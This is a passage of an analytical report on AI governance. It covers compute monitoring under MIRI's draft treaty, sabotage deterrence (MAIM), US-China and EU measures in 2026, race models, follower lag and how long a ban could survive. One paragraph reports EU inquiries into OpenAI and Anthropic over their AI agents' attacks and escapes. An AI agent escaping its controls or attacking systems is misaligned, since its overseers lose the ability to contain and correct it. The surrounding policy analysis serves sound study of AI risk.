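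Enforcing it requires knowing where the chips are. The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them, and look for existing ones using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether a company was training a new model or only running an old one.

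Scher and colleagues argue that tracking old chips is worthwhile even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The arithmetic supports them, since about 300 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Those chips would cost around $9 million and draw less than half a megawatt, so their electricity use would probably not reveal them. A 100-day run on the scale of Colossus would take about 200,000 H100s, which would be far harder to hide. Monitoring is therefore much more likely to catch a frontier-scale run than one just over the draft's limit.

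Governments can also restrict data centres, which are easy to find because the large ones are visible from space. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Restrictions on construction leave existing sites running, so a government that wanted to halt the work would have to close those too.

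### Limits on research

If developers could not train larger models, they could still look for better algorithms. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and because some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also discover a way to build AI with few chips, and monitoring chips would then achieve little.

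Research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on the fact that few people can do this research, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Someone who tested an idea alone on a few chips would probably escape notice.

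AI systems that do research weaken this kind of verification. A country could give them most of the work, so that few people would know about a secret project and inspectors would have few people to interview. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. In November 2025, they thought their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". A year later, OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for speeding up AI development, so the proposal may already need those extra controls.

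### An agreement between states

A national law stops work only within that country's reach. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a council that governed the halt, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. They would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the project. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems.

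Critics could object that governments might abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They also suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls. Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without an agreement.

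Another objection is that a country could leave the agreement and quickly resume the work with its existing chips. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay it by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. They rely instead on other members to detect and stop a country that breaks the rules.

The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Four countries outside it have built nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, a former member. That is a fairly good record for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Negotiations can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years, with interruptions, to agree on the START nuclear arms treaty,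 and a similar delay would be too long if superintelligence were five years away.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency.

### Threatening a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could lead states to restrain one another without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

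Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might either dominate them or lose control of the system. They consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The rivals would therefore have a motive and the means to disable the project before it succeeded. Each government would expect this and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

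They deny that they are advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggesting how to keep it stable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as promising, but argues that it would probably slow AI progress without halting it permanently. Threats could also lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the threat of nuclear retaliation was also meant to discourage escalation, and think careful management could have the same effect with AI.

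The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and happens inside computers. A government would need spies or hackers to learn how far a rival had got, and would then have to decide when to act. If the progress came from better algorithms running on existing chips, satellites would not detect it. If the explosion lasted a few months, the government might find out too late. It might also attack a harmless project because of a false alarm.

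### Where governments stood in December 2026

The measures that the EU, the United States and China had taken by early December fell well short of a halt.

| Measure in 2026 | Binding? | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August | Yes | Can restrict models in the EU, but largely exempt research |
| White House accord, September | No | Audits and oversight, with no limit on training |
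| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No | Talks, and warnings about incidents |
| US rules on remote access to advanced chips, November | Yes | Restrict the chips that Chinese developers can rent |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November | No | Concerns the use of AI in military decisions |

The EU had begun to use its powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

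In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so standards could differ between companies.

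Trump has encouraged the AI industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has "bristled" at anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is meant to keep America in the lead and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so its report is due in about February 2027. The force has also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its report could recommend binding rules, but a body meant to keep America ahead is unlikely to recommend a halt.

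The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said the talks were meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories need to stay ahead of China's. The leaders were due to meet again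 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the present US-China relationship allows. The incident channel could still make a later halt easier. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. Any agreement to limit AI development would need similar reporting.

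### Slowing down or stopping

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for slower progress. He proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. In the sequel, he rejected a pause. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Someone could support Amodei's proposal and oppose the statement, so a forecaster shouldn't count every call to slow down as support for a halt.

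A slowdown can delay an explosion as much as a halt does. Developers who work at half speed for four years end up two years behind, the same as if they had stopped for two years. Companies would probably accept a slowdown more easily, because they could keep improving their products. But a slowdown would be harder to verify than a halt. An inspector can check whether a data centre is training a large model, but there is no obvious way to measure "half speed" when progress also depends on algorithms.

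### Estimating the chance of a halt

The chance of a government halt depends first on who has to agree to it. Congress can pass an American ban with the president's signature, or override his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat supported a ban, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

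Crowell & Moring reports that some lawmakers in both parties support strong measures, including mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, but the result gives politicians more reason to act.

Trump could also act without a new law, for example by using export controls or emergency powers. The chance of an American halt before his term ends in January 2029 therefore depends heavily on whether he changes his mind.

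A halt that covered every leading developer would have to include both the United States and China. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the United States imposes a halt within five years, a 30% chance that China joins if it does, and a 50% chance that such a joint halt covers research and lasts at least a year. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. The 30% has to be China's chance of joining given an American halt, because an event alarming enough to make the American government stop the work would probably alarm the Chinese government as well. A forecaster who used China's chance of halting in general, say 5%, would get 0.25%, a sixth of the correct figure.

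These probabilities should change more in response to binding steps than to statements. A law that punished training above a set limit would be strong evidence that a halt was becoming more likely, as would compulsory registration of AI chips or giving inspectors the right to enter data centres. Another summit declaration about human control would be weak evidence, because a government gives up little by making one.

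Forecasts are most useful when the question has clear terms, such as whether the United States will, before 2030, have enforced a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP for at least 12 months. If the question is only "Will governments stop AI?", people can disagree about the answer even after the event. If the 12-month ban is unlikely, governments could still halt the work by other means, such as ordering data centres to close.

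In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that regulation would delay transformative AGI past 2043, which is equivalent to about 1.8% a year, or 9% over five years. Their estimate covers any regulation that causes a long enough delay, including licensing rules that merely slow the work. A complete halt by both the United States and China should be considerably less likely.

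## Whether a halt in one place moves the work elsewhere

The West Point cadets and staff who spoke with Chalmers thought an American ban would only help a foreign power build AI first. As Chalmers explains their reasoning, the American government would see AI+ as risky, but it would see Chinese AI+, for example, as far riskier. He thought there might even be an arms race once governments understood what an intelligence explosion could do.

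The same objection applies to companies. A developer that stops gives up its lead, and the next developer carries on. The explosion comes a few months later, under the control of people who were less willing to stop. Developers can foresee this, so none of them stops. If that is right, a forecaster should give halts a low probability and expect little delay from any that occur.

### A race that someone always wins

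*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

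A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore does not care which team succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

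*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity choose complete safety. Information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or both know each other's as well, the chance of disaster is two-thirds.

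Armstrong and colleagues' model explains why developers might keep racing even though they all recognise the danger. It can't show that a halt would fail, because it assumes that some team always builds AI. No team can drop out, and a team that takes every precaution only makes a rival more likely to win. The model also has no dates, so it doesn't imply any particular delay.

We can extend the model by letting one of two teams quit. Suppose the remaining team, with no competitor, then takes every precaution. The team that quits gets 1 − *e*. If *e* = 0.5 and skill matters little compared with taking risks (µ = 0.2), two racing teams would each choose a safety level of 0.2 and expect a payoff of 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15, while quitting would give 0.5. If skill matters more (µ = 1), racing gives 0.75 and quitting still gives 0.5.

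A team might sensibly stop even though it knows its rival will continue. The West Point reasoning is strongest if the American government considers Chinese AI+ almost as bad as a disaster, or if racing is not very dangerous. But when one team stops, the other still builds AI, so the halt can at most delay the explosion.

### Calculating the delay

The length of the delay depends on the follower's lag behind the leader and on its speed once the leader has stopped. Suppose the leader is *M* months from superintelligence, the follower is *L* months behind, and both have been progressing at the same speed. If the leader stops for good and the follower continues at *r* times its old speed, the delay in months is

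(*M* + *L*)/*r* − *M*

The table uses a leader that is 12 months from the goal and a follower that is six months behind.

| Follower's speed after the halt | Follower arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | None |
| Unchanged | 18 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 36 months | 24 months |

The delay equals the lag only if the follower keeps its old speed. Adding three months to the lag would increase the delay from six months to nine, but halving the follower's speed would increase it to 24 months. Speed matters even more when the goal is further away. If the leader had been three years from superintelligence, halving the follower's speed would have made the delay four years.

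A temporary halt by the leader can delay an intelligence explosion by no more than the length of the halt, provided the leader can pick up where it left off. A six-month halt would delay it by at most six months, even if the follower made no progress.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American AI companies have models of very similar capability. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with overlapping margins of error. The best Chinese model scored 145.

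Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Much of the newer evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best of these are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

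CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both Chinese models on hacking. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

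| Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–25 (Epoch AI) | General | 7 on average |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | Hacking | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6–7 |

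The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not get the best results from them.

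Some reports put the gap much lower. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a gap of 2.7% on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese one had 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But the percentage gap in points has little meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would leave the 56% unchanged and shrink the gap to 1.6%. None of these percentages shows how many months the follower needs to catch up.

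The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) says it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of Chinese developers' general lag, but the lag could be longer for particular abilities, including those that matter most for automating AI research.

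### What the followers get from the leader

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. They can invent better algorithms, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better algorithms gives them much chance of overtaking the leaders, and Epoch AI doubts that they innovate faster, because the leaders can run more experiments and generally pay better.

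Other groups can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from their competitors.

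Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, probably helps more. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, and about four billion are enough to transfer many of a reasoning model's abilities.

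Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. The growth rates given earlier produce a similar figure for the lead without distillation. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms add another threefold gain, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage is worth ln(16)/ln(13.5) years, or about 13 months.

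Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China is keeping up but could not do so without American help. China depends less on America for staff. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions remain in the United States, but a halt there might give some of them a reason to leave.

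### Why the measured lag can mislead

These lags describe followers copying a leader that is still advancing. When the leader stops, the follower can copy only until it catches up. After that it has to make its own discoveries, with no stronger model to learn from. A steady six-month lag therefore doesn't show that the follower could continue at the same speed alone.

Suppose the follower takes six months to catch up, as before, and then has to make the last 12 months of progress by itself. We can roughly measure its speed by the growth of its effective compute, with 13.5-fold a year as the normal rate. If its compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year but its algorithms stop improving, its speed is ln(4.5)/ln(13.5), or 58% of normal. That progress then takes about 21 months instead of 12.

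| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Speed after catching up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | Normal | 6 months |
| 4.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 78% | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 69% | 11 months |
| 4.5-fold | None | 58% | 15 months |
| 2-fold | None | 27% | 39 months |

The last two rows are extreme, because a developer with many good researchers would surely find some improvements. DeepSeek, for example, has already invented methods that others use. The table also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. If the leader's models would soon have done most of the research, its lead would have been growing, and a follower without such models might need much longer than six months to catch up. If the follower already had such models, it might progress faster than the table shows.

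Tests usually compare publicly available models, but the leading company may have a better one that it uses only internally. The follower would then be further behind than the tests suggest, and it couldn't train on the better model's outputs unless someone leaked or stole the model.

Other changes could speed the follower up. Customers and investors might switch to it, and researchers who wanted to continue their work might join it. Chip companies would need new buyers to replace the large orders they had lost. A government that saw its rival stop might decide that it could win, and so spend more. The follower in the first table would need to become only 1.5 times as fast to remove the delay completely.

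### How export controls affect the answer

Export controls could prevent much of this speedup. If American limits on selling and renting advanced chips to Chinese developers held during a halt, those developers could not simply buy the chips that American companies no longer wanted. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

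Export controls are imperfect. Some people have accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later, when China may make more of its own advanced chips. Export controls would therefore prolong the delay from a halt in 2027 more than the delay from a halt in 2035.

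Export controls also affect how long American companies think they can slow down without losing their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. With a six-month lead, the limit is six months if the follower keeps its normal speed, or a year if the controls halve that speed.

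Amodei's limit concerns who is ahead, not when superintelligence arrives. In the example where the follower's algorithms stop improving, the follower catches up with the leader after six months but needs another 21 months before it could start an intelligence explosion.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would persuade the United States to slow down. People in Washington told Qian they wanted stricter controls so that the country could get further ahead and then feel more comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say clearly how far ahead was enough. Qian thinks the anxiety is more psychological than technical and could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development. Years of leading have not made the worry go away, which supports this view. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, described a lead of six to nine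 months as a reason "every month counts".

### Whether rivals would slow down too

The objection assumes that the follower wants to continue as fast as it can, but it might choose to slow down. Even if it didn't, some of the slowdown calculated above would still happen, because the follower would have less to copy.

Chinese companies might have less reason to hurry once nobody was ahead of them. They have often competed by offering cheaper models, and Epoch AI suggests that different developers may not be racing towards the same thing. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Building the world's most capable system would be expensive for companies that make little from their models, unless the Chinese government paid for it.

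A rival government may also fear losing control of superintelligence, and would have no reason to welcome an uncontrollable system built by a company in its own country. In the race model, this fear would make complete safety more attractive, and lower enmity would make it easier to accept that someone else might finish first. However, officials may fear an American victory more than an accident.

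A halt could also make an agreement possible. A government that has stopped its own companies can ask others to stop without seeming to want only an advantage, and it can offer inspections to prove that it has stopped. But a government that stops first gives up something to bargain with. If China expected the United States to stay stopped whatever happened, China could gain the lead by refusing to join. A halt that would end after six months unless China joined would avoid this problem, and the United States would lose little of its lead in that time.

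The evidence that followers rely on the leader is much stronger than the evidence that they would stop voluntarily. El Financiero reports that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down, and that it is unclear how the balance between them would change if they did. A one-sided American halt would therefore probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, but it is much less likely to make them stop altogether.

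### Who has to stop

All of the work moves elsewhere if another developer has the chips, staff, knowledge and legal freedom to continue at the leader's old speed. If the other developer lacks some of these, only part of the work moves. None of it moves if nobody else has enough of them, or if everyone who does is under the same halt.

| Who stops | Who can continue | Relocation | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
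| One leading American company | Other American companies | Almost complete | Weeks or a few months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | Partial | Several months to a few years |
| All Chinese companies | American companies | Complete | Little or none |
| Every country with large amounts of compute | Small or secret projects | Almost none at first | At least as long as the halt holds |

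A halt by one company causes the least delay because its rivals are close. They buy the same kinds of chip and can hire its researchers without asking them to emigrate. Anthropic, for example, carried on during OpenAI's September pause. Stopping a single Chinese company would matter even less. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The delay would be longer if the halted company had a large secret lead, perhaps because its AI systems had begun to do most of its research.

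An American halt would have a larger effect because the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose the United States is a year from superintelligence when it halts, China is four to eight months behind, and China moves at 58% to 100% of normal speed after catching up. The halt would then delay superintelligence by four to 17 months. If the United States is three years away, the range becomes four to about 34 months. Strict export controls could lengthen the delay, and a Chinese crash programme could shorten it.

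Whether the work moves also depends on what the ban covers. A law that only prohibited training in American data centres would let American companies continue abroad with the same researchers and methods. To stop them, the law would have to cover the companies and the chips they own or rent in other countries. Even then, open-weight models that had already been released would remain available. A developer elsewhere could start from one only several months behind the frontier, but would need many chips to improve it much.

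A halt that included both the United States and China would leave few places for the work to go. At the earlier growth rates, a country outside the halt with 1% of the leading country's compute would be ln(100)/ln(13.5) years behind, or about 21 months. It could not close the gap by copying, because nobody would be releasing better models. To keep its compute growing, it would need chips from Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands. If those governments blocked the exports, the country would have to improve its algorithms on the chips it already had, buy chips illegally, or spend years building its own industry.

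## How long an obstacle must last to block an explosion for good

A halt that covered every country with enough chips would prevent the work from moving elsewhere, but only while the halt lasted. To block an intelligence explosion permanently, an obstacle must also meet the persistence requirement by lasting, or continuing to recur, for as long as someone could otherwise resume the work.

This condition is hard to meet. As long as some people can build superintelligence and want to, prevention has to work every year, because each lapse gives them another chance and they only have to succeed once. A worldwide ban that held for 50 years and then collapsed would only have delayed the explosion by about 50 years.

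### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a general version of this argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may change when people get a capability, but not whether they get it. Bostrom argues that progress in other fields also helps neglected technologies. Better instruments and wider knowledge may open an indirect route to a technology, or make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

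A ban meant to last for centuries would have to cover indirect routes to superintelligence as well as the training of large AI models. One is adding electronic implants to human brains. Chalmers counts such a brain as AI+ if it is intelligent enough, and thinks such brains might find further ways to enhance themselves, though their biological parts would probably limit them. Another is uploading, which Bostrom describes as scanning a brain in detail and running it as software. An upload could speed up research without being cleverer than the original person, because its owner could copy it within minutes or hours and run the copies faster. Neither route is close to working today.

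The conjecture applies only if development continues. If a disaster or a worldwide regime ended nearly all research, the conjecture could be true and superintelligence might still never come.

Bostrom also describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left other science alone would be an example of this. Anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that such a ban would fail, so they can't use the conjecture to prove it.

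Even if the conjecture is true, humanity might know how to build superintelligence and choose not to, just as several countries have had hydrogen bombs for decades without using one in war. But only a few governments have to hold back from using hydrogen bombs, whereas thousands of companies and laboratories would have to hold back if superintelligence became cheap to build.

Chalmers makes a weaker claim than Bostrom's conjecture, writing only that it is "not obvious" that prevention could succeed indefinitely. How justified his doubt is depends on how likely a ban is to fail each year.

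### The chance that a ban survives

Let λ be the hazard rate for a ban's failure. If it stays the same, the chance that the ban survives *T* years is

(1 − λ)^*T*

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting 69 years. If the annual chance of failure is 5%, the ban has an even chance of lasting about 14 years, and at 0.1%, about 690 years.

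No ban with a constant risk of failure can last forever, however small the risk. A ban has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk falls fast enough for the sum of the risks over all years to be finite. The table compares three bans that each have a 1% risk of failing in the first year. The second ban's risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third, and so on. The third ban's risk falls by 2% of its value every year.

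| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, … | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Falls by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

The second ban is certain to fail eventually, even though its yearly risk falls towards zero, because the sum of its yearly risks (1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 and so on) grows without limit. The third ban's yearly risks add up to only 0.5, so if it survives the first few centuries it will probably never fail.

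The risk might fall because people get used to the ban and fewer of them know how to do the forbidden work. It might rise because the alarm that led to the ban fades, or new governments inherit an agreement they would not have made.

As with an uncertain window, a forecaster who is unsure of λ should average the survival probabilities, not the rates. If λ is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year, the chance that the ban survives 300 years is about 40%, the average of 5% and 74%. The longer the ban lasts, the more likely it is that λ is the lower rate. If it survived its first century, the probability that λ is 0.1% would rise from 50% to 71%.

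### Lapses and deadlines

A lapse in a ban does not have to lead to an explosion, because governments might restore the ban within a year, before anyone had assembled enough chips and staff to make much progress. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, governments restore it each time, and one lapse in four lasts long enough for someone to start an explosion. The yearly risk of an explosion is then 0.5%, and the chance of avoiding one for a century is 61%. If every lapse led to an explosion, that chance would be 13%.

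A temporary obstacle can also make a prediction with a deadline wrong. Suppose we read Chalmers's "before too long", which allows an extra century or so for the last steps, as four centuries from 2010. A halt from 2027 to 2410 would make the prediction of superintelligence by 2410 false but leave his conditional argument intact. A ban with a 1% yearly risk of failure has a 2% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 0.1% yearly risk has a 68% chance.

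Chalmers considers the date essential to his conclusion. Hanson had objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, and that this might be enough for AI+ but not for AI++. By his own standard, an obstacle that delayed superintelligence for many centuries would defeat the interesting part of the prediction.

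People making practical plans usually have much nearer deadlines. If a ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, which could cover the whole career of someone deciding what to work on now.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

The calculations so far treat a ban's terms as fixed. If a ban limits how much computation developers may use for training, better algorithms weaken it every year, even if everyone obeys it.

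Suppose a government sets the limit 1,000 times below the amount of computation that would produce a dangerous system today. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the limit stops being low enough after

ln(1000)/ln(*g*) years

At *g* = 3, the rate *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports, this takes about 6.3 years.

Recent estimates of *g* differ widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results for 179 AI models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

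*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability and *F* is the computation used to train it. The number *k* shows how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

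The weak point is *k*, which comes from only three groups of four Llama models. The implied value of *g* is about five for the first group and four for the second, but about 20 for the third, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range for *g* is 1 to 50.

They also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year if training computation stayed fixed. On their scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 points above the original GPT-4. At that rate, an equal gain would take about three and a half years, or two to ten years given the uncertainty.

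*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a much lower value of *g*, about 2.1. An earlier estimate was that the computation needed to train language models halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *g* about 2.8. The paper tried to reproduce those gains by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation, and together they saved less than nine-tenths. The paper reached 2.1 by extrapolating to larger models.

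| Basis for *g* | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the limit is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration of slow progress | 1.5-fold | 17 years |
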